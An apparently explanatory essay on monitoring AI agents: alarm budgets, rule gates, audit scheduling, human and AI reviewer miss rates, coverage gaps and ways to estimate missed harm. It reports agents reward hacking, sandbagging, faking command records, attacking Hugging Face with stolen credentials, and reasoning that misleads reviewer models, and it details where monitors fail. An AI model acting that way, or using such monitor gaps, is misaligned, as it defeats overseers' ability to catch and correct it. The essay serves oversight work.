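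The saving matters because a monitor that reasons in words can use more computation than the agent it watches. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), one such monitor needed 4 to 8 times the agent's own computation per action, even in the monitor's best case. For agents that use only part of their network for each token, it needed 41 to 64 times the agent's computation. A call to the monitor took 33 seconds, longer than the agents' own turns, while reading the agent's activations took microseconds.

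Fixed rules can also serve as the first stage. In *StepShield* (2026), rules settled 74.2% of agents' steps and left the rest to a language model, cutting the cost of monitoring by the same percentage. Raising the share of rogue behaviour from 1% to 20% increased the share of steps sent to the model only from 25.1% to 26.9%. An operator can therefore predict the cost fairly well without knowing how common rogue behaviour is, but cannot tell from the cost how much harmful behaviour the rules wrongly clear.

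In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) measured both the saving and the lost catches. Their first stage is a gate, a set of rules that selects which actions a language model audits before the agent runs them. Some rules apply to single actions, and others to sequences, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The same language model, in a separate role, rewrote the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of misses and false alarms. Zhang, Yang and Xu then tested the final rules and instructions on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

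| | Every action audited | Tuned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs caught | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false alarms, but its catch rate was nearly nine percentage points lower. Tuning was essential because the original rules caught only 37.0% of unsafe runs. The auditor caught ten unsafe runs only when it received every action. In five of these, the gate had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe. In the other five, the auditor received the relevant actions but rated them too mildly.

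The catch rates are uncertain because the auditor's provider refused some requests over harmful content in the records, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. Of the gate's 59 catches, 14 depended on a refusal, and without those 14 its catch rate could be as low as 55.6%. The false-alarm rates are based on four safe runs versus eight, and on a separate validation set the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of safe runs.

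If the figures hold for the example traffic, the gate would raise about 5,900 fewer false alarms a day and miss 1.7 more episodes. At $20 a review, it is the better choice if a miss costs less than about $68,000, not counting the tokens saved. But it would still raise about 5,900 false alarms a day, so this operator would need another stage before the alarms reached people.

### Placing a fixed number of audits

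When several agents work together, an operator also has to decide where in the work to spend a limited number of audits. One agent's error can enter another's input and spread from there. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, draw the agents' outputs as a graph, with arrows showing which outputs depend on which. They give each output a weight:

weight = rounds since its agent's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

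An unaudited output adds its weight to every later output it can reach without passing through an audit. The scheduler places audits one at a time, each where it would remove the most accumulated weight, until the budget runs out. If an audit finds a problem, the system redoes only the affected work.

In the tests, 20% of the agents were instructed to sabotage the task. On a set of coordination problems, sabotage cut the average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and the scheduled audits brought it back to 0.82. Across three sets of tasks, the method used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than two heavier defences, in which agents either inspect each other at every round or debate. Those defences usually scored slightly higher.

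Varying the budget on a set of reasoning problems gives something close to the slope rule in practice:

| Share of candidate outputs audited | Score under attack | Total tokens | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 6,900 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.860 | 8,180 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 0.893 | 11,310 | 12.0% |

The first increase in the budget raised the score by about eight points per thousand extra tokens, and the second by about one. On an open-ended research task, auditing every output scored slightly worse than auditing 60% of them. With 40% of outputs audited, the scheduler scored 0.860 on the reasoning problems and 0.902 on the research task, compared with 0.820 and 0.821 for random placement. These results can't show how many sabotaged outputs got past the audits, because they measure task score rather than miss rate.

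### Harm without a usable price

The cost model needs a figure for *c*, but nobody has one for the worst harms. Even in medicine, according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are usually unknown and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* adds that the ratio between them is subjective and varies from one clinician or patient to another. Doctors can work with a range of plausible thresholds. For an agent that might help to release a pathogen or disable a power grid, the plausible range covers several rows of the table for A and B, and the daily review bill could be anywhere from $100,000 to $2 million.

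Adding up expected costs is also harder to justify when harm is irreversible. The formula counts one disaster costing $1 billion the same as 100,000 losses of $10,000, although a company could survive the small losses and not the disaster. Much of the damage would also fall on people who had no say in how it was priced.

An operator can instead set a limit on the miss rate first, then find the monitor and threshold that meet it with the fewest alarms. Millard and colleagues list three accepted ways to set a threshold: a minimum share caught, a fixed budget, and relative costs. At a miss-rate limit of 10%, monitor A needs 5,017 alarms a day and monitor B about 46,700. At 40%, A needs about 2,600 and B needs 212. The ranking changes at 30%, where the curves cross, so the operator still has to choose the limit before choosing the monitor.

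Any limit still implies a range of prices for a miss, because Molchan and Keilis-Borok prove that every point on the best achievable curve minimises some loss. An operator who owns both monitors and sets a 10% limit is acting as if a miss costs between $16,000 and $167,000. That limit would be hard to defend for a harm that everyone agrees is far worse. Starting with a limit helps because people can argue about how many episodes they will tolerate more easily than about the dollar value of a catastrophe, and then use the implied price as a check.

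A strict limit on the miss rate can also require more reviews than an operator can pay for. On Turan's difficult test actions, the monitor had to flag nearly every safe action to avoid missing any unsafe ones. In the example, a 1% limit requires about 20,000 reviews a day. An operator who can't pay for that many has to find a better monitor or let the agents do less.

A limit on the miss *rate* does not cap the number of misses either. At a 10% miss rate, the example operator would still miss two episodes a day, or 730 a year, and twice as many if the traffic doubled. That may be tolerable for careless file deletions but not for anything catastrophic. For the worst harms, it makes more sense to limit the expected number of misses and to handle the sessions that could cause such harms separately from the rest. If only 50 sessions a day have access to tools that could do irreversible damage,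 reviewing each one before the agent acts costs $1,000 a day and leaves 160 reviews for the rest of the traffic.

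## What reviewers do with the alarms

An alarm prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises the harm. AI companies rely on human reviewers for this when they monitor their own internal agents, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. The cost model for the alarm budget assumed that reviewers recognise every harmful session they open. If they recognise only a share *q* of them,

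end-to-end catch rate = (1 − *n*) × *q*.

Monitor B catches 12 of the day's 20 episodes, or 60%. If reviewers confirm 67% of its true alarms (*q* = 67%), they find 8 of those 12, and the end-to-end catch rate is 40%. Raising *q* to 83% would add two episodes a day, as many as replacing B with a monitor that catches 75% of episodes with the same number of alarms. The operator has to measure *q* on sessions that the monitor flags, since reviewers may do much better on blatant test cases.

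Reviewers also confirm some false alarms. If they confirm 10% of B's 200 false alarms, they confirm 20 harmless sessions along with the 8 harmful ones, and only 29% of the confirmed cases are real. An operator who suspends accounts whenever a reviewer confirms an alarm would then suspend up to 20 innocent customers a day.

### A game of approving commands

It is realistic to assume that a reviewer misses a third of threats, judging by a browser game in which players supervised an imaginary coding agent and approved or denied its commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one threat in three.

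Wauters also gives that result as a mean accuracy of 66.3%. If this accuracy counts safe commands too, a player who approved everything would have scored about the same. The miss rates for each type of threat are clearer:

| Type of threat | Example | Share that players approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting every file on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Planting a scheduled task | 23.8% |
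| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a misspelt name | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Reading cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players did worst on "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. The command runs a script stored in the project, and the log just above the approval prompt showed that this script sent its output to an outside server. Across three commands like this, players missed 52.5% of the threats, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run outside code. Giving reviewers the whole session as context doesn't help much if they read only the flagged command.

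Some players caught threats mainly by blocking many commands. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players also often blocked some routine commands, such as clearing out old build files (45%). By contrast, 7% of players approved everything.

The game doesn't show what *q* would be in a real review team. The players were volunteers with little time, which probably raised their miss rate. But they knew that threats were coming, and threats were six times as common in the game as harmful sessions are among B's alarms. Both factors probably lowered the miss rate. Misses rose towards the end of each run, possibly from fatigue, but Wauters notes that players may have rushed as the clock ran down.

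### Rare targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews controlled experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. Miss rates in these studies rose from 10% to 30–40% when experimenters made targets rarer and changed nothing else. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, and they may also give up the search sooner, but they don't become much worse at telling targets from other items. In ROC terms, they mostly move along the same curve towards fewer false alarms and more misses.

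The prevalence of targets among the alarms a reviewer sees is the monitor's precision. For Monitor B, 5.7% of alarms contain a harmful episode. For Monitor A at its 5% point, 18 of 5,017 alarms do, or 0.36%. That is about the prevalence of cancer in North American breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women.

A larger alarm budget can therefore make reviewers less accurate as well as busier. Suppose they recognise 67% of the harmful sessions among B's alarms but only 45% of those among A's. They would then confirm about eight episodes a day with either monitor, although A requires 24 times as many reviews. These two values of *q* are invented, but an operator who assumes the same *q* at every threshold will probably overestimate the benefit of lowering the threshold.

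Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, miss rates are as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not explain all of those misses.

How rare a problem is within a queue also affects how often reviewers miss it. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, twelve observers looked for specific objects and for broader categories of object at the same time. They missed 23% of the category targets when the two types were equally common. When category targets were rarer, they missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. If most alarms concern leaked passwords, reviewers may well overlook the occasional case of sabotage.

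The remedy depends partly on why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If that is right, shorter shifts and more varied work might help. If people miss targets because they have learned to expect nothing, the operator has to change those expectations.

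Feedback can change how readily reviewers report a target, but it can backfire. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells. In these experiments, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they were told whether each answer was right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In a breast-screening task, by contrast, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many targets. Telling reviewers the outcome of every alarm could increase misses, but without any feedback they would struggle to learn what new kinds of harm look like.

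Other remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only one raised detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also raised false alarms. The evidence on slowing people down is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which forced delays did reduce the effect.

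An operator could imitate the bursts by planting known harmful sessions in the queue. If 20 of the 210 daily reviews are planted and the other 190 are B's alarms, about 15% of the queue is harmful instead of 5.7%. But reviewers then see about 11 real episodes a day instead of 12, so they confirm more real episodes only if planting raises *q* from 67% to more than 75%. Either way, planting gives the operator a running estimate of *q* if the planted sessions resemble real ones.

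All of this evidence comes from people looking at images. Searching a transcript may be easier, because the reviewer starts from a flagged action, or harder, because the reviewer must also understand what the agent was trying to do.

### Queues and false alarms at work

A budget set exactly at capacity, like the one for monitor B, produces a queue that never clears, and even a team with some slack can have long delays. Suppose one reviewer is always on duty, so that 210 reviews a day allows just under seven minutes for each. If alarms arrive at random and review times vary widely (strictly, if they follow an exponential distribution), the average time from alarm to verdict is

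review time / (1 − share of capacity in use).

| Alarms a day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 50% | 14 minutes |
| 168 | 80% | 34 minutes |
| 190 | 90% | 72 minutes |

An agent that acts every 20 seconds takes about 100 actions in 34 minutes, twice the length of a session in the example. Unless the alarm pauses the agent, the average verdict therefore arrives after the session has ended.

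Reviewers under this pressure have a strong incentive to skim. At 190 alarms a day, cutting each review from seven minutes to five would reduce the average time to a verdict from 72 minutes to 15. Managers would see the delay fall at once but would not see any extra misses, because nobody reopens a session that a reviewer has cleared.

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch companies' networks, have worked with alarms like B's for decades. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that often more than 95% of the alarms from intrusion detectors are false, compared with 94% of B's, and that analysts have to assess hundreds or thousands of them. It cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are frequent, but adds that there are few quantitative experiments on security analysts. After twenty years, Axelsson's guess that officers would start ignoring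 alarms had still had little direct testing. *Cry Wolf* offers a platform for such tests, with real alarms from a university's network.

*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a test that an agent operator could copy. The experimenters inject synthetic attacks into the traffic that analysts watch and compare two configurations that show the same alerts about the attacks but different numbers of irrelevant ones. Any difference in the analysts' reports therefore comes from the noise. The experimenters expected less noise to help analysts identify attacks but not to affect how well they investigated them. If the same holds for people reviewing agents, an operator should look for the harm from false alarms in the sessions that reviewers clear, since a careful write-up of a confirmed case is little evidence that they judged the others correctly.

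MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes an AI developer whose automated checks flagged more than 10% of its mix of training environments for broken tasks, misconfiguration or opportunities to cheat. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives and left the flawed environments in use.

Teams can also respond to noise by stopping the detector from raising certain alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Each one visibly lowers the alarm fraction but may also raise the miss rate without the operator seeing it. It makes sense to give every exclusion an expiry date and to rerun old harmful cases against the revised rules.

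### AI auditors on labelled transcripts

When human reviewers are overloaded, AI models can read transcripts for them. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, used AI reviewers to search for cheating in its tests because it was not feasible for people to read every transcript. How far an operator can trust AI reviewers depends on how well they perform on transcripts that people have already judged.

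The evaluation group METR (2025) built a dataset for this purpose, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and confirmed that 1,014 of those were harmless. The harmful behaviour is mainly reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. The dataset has 103 spontaneous examples of reward hacking, but METR instructed the agents to underperform in nearly all the sandbagging examples. It then had a model remove mentions of the instruction from the agents' reasoning.

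METR estimates that 6% of the labels on the 8,229 unreviewed "harmless" transcripts are wrong. If all the mislabeled transcripts are harmful, a perfect monitor would appear to have a 6% false-alarm rate on that set. METR therefore tested monitors only on the reviewed transcripts, but there are too few of them to test a false-alarm limit as low as the 0.2% in the running example.

METR chose a false-alarm rate of about 5% because it estimated that its staff could handle that rate during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. In one of the glaring misses, an agent asked to make a program run faster instead slowed the scoring program's clock by a factor of 1,000. The monitor gave it a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and described its work as "valid algorithmic optimizations".

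Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran these tests with two of METR's original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, and the sandbagging figure had barely changed in a year. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. An operator who relies on a model as a reviewer needs a rule for handling refusals, or any misbehavior in the unlabeled logs will be missed.

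Hall and Thompson studied false alarms at scale and found that trying harder to catch every real problem left more false alarms to sift through. On the example traffic, a 5% false alarm rate would overwhelm the reviewers, as it does with monitor A. At the 1.9% base rate of the coding sessions, the same rate means roughly three false alarms for every real problem caught, which a reviewer could manage. An operator can't use MALT to tell which of these situations to expect, since METR warns that the frequency of harmful labels in it isn't a meaningful base rate.

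They conclude that the auditors they tested don't look feasible where people need to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for measuring how common bad behaviour is. The two jobs differ because false alarms can be subtracted from a total even when nobody knows which alarms are false. Rearranging the earlier formula for the alarm fraction gives

*b* = (τ − *f*) / (1 − *n* − *f*).

Suppose an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% catch rate flags 6.5% of sessions. Reviewers can then calculate the base rate without reading any alarms. It is (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%.

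The subtraction becomes unreliable when harm is very rare. At the example's base rate of 0.02%, the same auditor would flag 5.015% of sessions, nearly all of them harmless. If the operator believed the false-alarm rate was 5% but it was actually 5.1%, the formula would give a base rate of about 0.15%, almost eight times the true rate. An operator can therefore use a noisy auditor to track common misbehaviour, such as cutting corners on tests, but not to count rare catastrophes.

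### Errors of AI reviewers

Investigators need AI reviewers to do more than assign scores, and the known errors in that additional work are more worrying. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days studying about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI had to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

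That comes to about $300 a transcript, fifteen times the $20 assumed for a review in the example, although the money paid for many analyses of the same material. METR says people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors the analysis agents made.

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More seriously for a monitor, the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. A second, asked to check the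 first one's work, suggested that it had overstated the problem, because the attacker got approval from the other agents on the message board.

A search also finds only what someone thinks to look for. An early sweep for deception missed that agents were faking records of their own commands. After the researchers came across examples, they searched specifically for tampering, and follow-up work found at least 96 cases, in about 7% of the transcripts. All the successful fakes METR found were small experiments and obvious once someone looked.

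About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. METR saw no case of the model lying in its reports but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Using a reviewer model from another developer would reduce this risk, though the same argument can still fool different models.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer is an easier precaution. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which an AI reviewer went through more than 140,000 transcripts and missed the behaviour it was looking for. Claude's reasoning had convinced the reviewer that the environment was simulated. The reviewer flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it saw that reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results.

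But an operator who always hides the reasoning will miss some misbehavior that the reasoning would reveal. On MALT, hiding it made little difference for reward hacking, which shows up in the agent's code, but meaningfully reduced detection of sandbagging, which may leave no other trace. It is safer to review each session twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either review flags it. This takes twice as much computation and produces more false alarms, so the operator has to set stricter thresholds for both reviews to stay within the alarm budget.

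People still have to read what analysis agents produce. METR's agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the researchers found hard to check because the underlying messages made little sense without their context. The researchers had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps they ran over the full set of transcripts.

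## Estimating the miss rate on live traffic

An operator can count alarms every day and have reviewers judge which were real, but can't count misses the same way because people rarely open a session that raised no alarm. In the running example, monitor B misses 8 of the day's 20 harmful episodes. Its operator sees at most the 12 it caught and can't tell from those that there were 20.

### What an alarm count leaves open

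OpenAI released an unusually detailed alarm count in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking had checked tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

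From these figures, a rough alarm fraction would be 0.01% if the 1,000 alerts came from 10 million runs, or 0.002% if they came from 50 million. Both are less than a twentieth of monitor B's alarm fraction, and about seven alerts a day is a light load for reviewers.

The miss rate could still be almost anything. Suppose all 1,000 alerts were real. If the runs contained 1,100 episodes of that severity, the monitor missed 9% of them, and if they contained 100,000, it missed 99%. The absence of alerts at the top severity level is also weak evidence that no such episodes occurred, unless the monitor is known to be good at catching them. If it catches only 10% of them, there is a 5% chance that 28 episodes would produce no alert.

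OpenAI had one check on misses, which was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports, since even 30 reports without a miss would be compatible with a miss rate of 9.5%. The bigger problem is that employees report what they notice, and incidents that are easier for them to notice are probably easier for a monitor to catch too. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

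### Traffic the monitor never reads

A monitor misses every episode in traffic that doesn't reach it. If *c* is the share of harmful episodes that occur in traffic the monitor reads, and *n* is its miss rate on that traffic,

overall miss rate = 1 − *c*(1 − *n*).

In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage. Later figures suggest lower coverage. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI that summer by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The two estimated that 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

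Coverage of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looked much better, with 99.2% of its internal traffic eligible for monitoring. But Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that the system didn't monitor compaction, the step that condenses a long record to make room for more work. This probably left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July, though the estimate is rough because OpenAI hadn't logged the necessary data. OpenAI fixed the problem during the exercise and says it has since expanded coverage, which METR has not checked.

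If harm is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, 94% coverage would raise monitor B's miss rate from 40% to 44%, and 75% coverage would raise it to 55%. Even a perfect monitor would miss a quarter of the harm at 75% coverage. If harm is twice as common in the unmonitored quarter, only 60% of harmful episodes occur in monitored traffic, and B's overall miss rate is 64%. Such a difference is plausible because unusual setups are harder to connect to a monitor and less likely to have other safeguards.

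Gaps can also go unnoticed for a long time, because a monitor that receives no traffic looks the same as one that finds no harm. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had previously overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, but the uses still not covered have to be counted as missed.

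### Reading unflagged sessions at random

The most direct way to estimate misses is to read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. If reviewers read *m* of them and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*m* of all such sessions are harmful. The same calculation gives the smallest usable sample for setting a threshold.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged sessions, spread over several weeks, and find no harm. Up to 0.1% of unflagged sessions could still be harmful, which would be about 100 misses a day out of 99,800. With 12 catches a day, the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 89%. To lower the upper limit to 10 misses a day, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 sessions and find no harm in any of them. At $20 each, those reviews would cost $600,000 and occupy the whole review team for 143 days, and the miss rate could still be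 as high as 45%.

Monitor B misses 8 episodes a day, so reviewers who read 30,000 sessions would find an average of 2.4 misses, with only a 9% chance of finding none. To estimate the average number of misses to within 25%, they would need to find about 60, which would mean reading around 770,000 sessions.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is much more practical when harm is common. At the 1.9% base rate of the earlier coding sessions, a monitor with B's error rates would leave harm in about 0.8% of unflagged sessions. Reviewers who read 3,000 of these would find about 23 harmful ones, enough to estimate the number of misses to within about 40%.

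All these figures assume that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. If they recognise only 67% of cases, finding no harm in 3,000 sessions is consistent with up to about 150 misses a day instead of 100. Reviewers may do even worse on unflagged sessions than on alarms, since only about one unflagged session in 12,500 is harmful and people miss more when targets are rare. Reading one session at a time also can't reveal harm spread over several.

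An operator can save money by having a strong AI auditor read the sample and having people check only the sessions it flags. At 50 cents a session, auditing 30,000 sessions would cost $15,000. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,500 alarms, which would cost another $30,000 to check. If the auditor catches 80% of harmful sessions, finding none in the sample would put the upper bound on misses at about 12.5 a day instead of 10. But an auditor that catches 80% of harmful sessions in general may catch a far smaller share of those that have already got past another monitor.

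### Reading more of the suspicious ones

Reviewers can find misses faster by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold. To keep the estimate unbiased, each miss found must be weighted by one divided by the chance that its session would be read. If reviewers read half of the sessions just below the threshold and 1% of the rest, each miss found just below the threshold counts as 2 and each miss found elsewhere counts as 100.

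For a given number of reads, the estimate is most precise when the number in each score band is proportional to

√(sessions in the band × misses in the band).

The operator has to guess the number of misses in each band. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every session has some chance of being read.

How much this saves depends on how well the monitor ranks the episodes it misses. At a 0.2% false-alarm rate, monitor A misses 14 episodes a day, but 12 are among the 4,800 or so sessions ranked just below the alarm threshold. With three score bands, divided at A's 5% and 20% false-alarm rates, reviewers would need about a fifth as many reads as with random selection. Monitor B misses 8 episodes, of which 3 are among the 4,800 sessions just below its threshold and another 3 are among the 80,000 with the lowest scores. With B, the same method would still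 need about three quarters as many reads as random selection.

Reviewers rarely find misses in low-scoring sessions, but skipping those sessions altogether biases the estimated miss rate downward. With monitor B, someone who read all of the next 4,800 sessions by score and none below them would find 3 misses and estimate the miss rate at 3 in 15, or 20%, which is half the true rate. Including a few low-scoring sessions removes this bias but increases the variance of the estimate, because each miss found in the group sampled at 1% adds 100 to the estimated number of misses.

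### Planted cases and published error rates

An operator can plant harmful sessions in live traffic to measure misses without searching through harmless sessions. If the operator runs 200 test attacks through the live system and the monitor catches 120, its miss rate on those attacks is 40%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 47%. This rate applies to real harmful sessions only if the test attacks resemble them.

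Published error rates for two deployed systems that check coding agents' actions show how much the choice of cases matters. The systems are the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and Auto-review decides whether Codex may take an action outside it. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a third-party test of auto mode on 128 constructed scenarios.

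| System | Harmful cases | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overstepping actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a user study | 11% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 142 overstepping actions in constructed scenarios | 81% | besthub.dev |
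| Auto-review | Synthetic overstepping actions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Runs from the hard part of MonitoringBench | 3.9% | Trębacz and colleagues |

Tests of auto mode found miss rates from 5.7% to 81%. The tests used different versions of the system and also different kinds of cases. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A synthetic attempt to send secrets to a stranger's server rarely raises the question of whether the user agreed, so it is probably easier to judge.

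The 17% figure comes closest to a miss rate on real traffic, but it is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, and its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed, and the classifier may well miss a larger share of those.

Part of the 81% comes from actions that auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier, such as editing files inside the project. Among the kinds of action that go to the classifier, the miss rate was 70%, still far above Anthropic's figure. The overall false-alarm rate was also high, at 20%, so a stricter threshold alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

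Coverage matters even more for Auto-review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were never sent to Auto-review. Auto-review denied 7 of the other 720, an alarm fraction of 0.07% of all actions. The figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. On MonitoringBench, a run counts as caught if Auto-review rejects any action in it, which is the loosest of the matching rules.

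A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs suggests that miss rates can be far higher in use than on a developer's own test set. Prompt injections succeeded in 19.0% of attempts against Codex with full access and in 5.8% with Auto-review. If the same share of attacks would have succeeded without Auto-review in both cases, it missed about 30% of the dangerous ones, compared with the 0.7% that Trębacz and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because the agents ran on a newer model and some attacks may never have produced a request for Auto-review to judge. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

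Test cases become less informative once developers use them to improve the monitor. Apollo Research therefore gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

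Even unrealistic test cases can show whether a monitor is running. If an operator plants ten cases a day and the monitor normally catches 60% of them, the chance that it catches none in a day is about one in 10,000. If the operator did this on every route by which traffic reaches the monitor, they would notice a complete gap within a day rather than after eleven months.

### Comparing two monitors

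Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. An operator can do the same with two monitors. Suppose monitor B catches 12 episodes, a second monitor catches 10, and 8 are in both lists. B has caught 80% of the second monitor's episodes. If it catches the same share of all episodes, the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

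The two monitors together found 14 of an estimated 15 episodes, so we estimate that both missed one. B missed an estimated 3 of the 15, a miss rate of 20%.

But there were 20 episodes that day, and six escaped both monitors. The method assumes that an episode's chance of being caught by one monitor doesn't depend on whether the other caught it. If that were true, the two lists would share about six episodes. They share eight because both monitors tend to catch blatant episodes and miss subtle ones. The usual formula gives a standard error of only about 1.2 episodes, so the operator would be confident in a range that excludes the true number.

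The user study in the table can test the method because the total number of dangerous commands is known. A research vendor swapped one permission prompt in each of 1,053 sessions for a dangerous command. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the commands and the human testers blocked 143, including 6 that auto mode had allowed, so both blocked the other 137. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 978 commands, with 35 escaping both, but 110 actually did. It also estimates auto mode's miss rate at 4%, when the true rate was 11%.

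OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports is an extreme case of the same problem. When every report is already on the monitor's list, the formula gives a total equal to the monitor's own count, so the estimated miss rate is zero whether there were five reports or 500.

Monitors that read different material should make less similar errors. The auto mode classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic considers it complementary to a monitor that reads the reasoning. However, if one monitor tends to catch what the other misses, their lists overlap too little and the estimate of the total is too high. An operator with two similar monitors can reasonably treat the estimate as a minimum. The operator could also use planted cases, where the total is known, to measure how dependent the monitors' errors are, though the dependence may differ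 on real cases.

### Borrowing someone else's base rate

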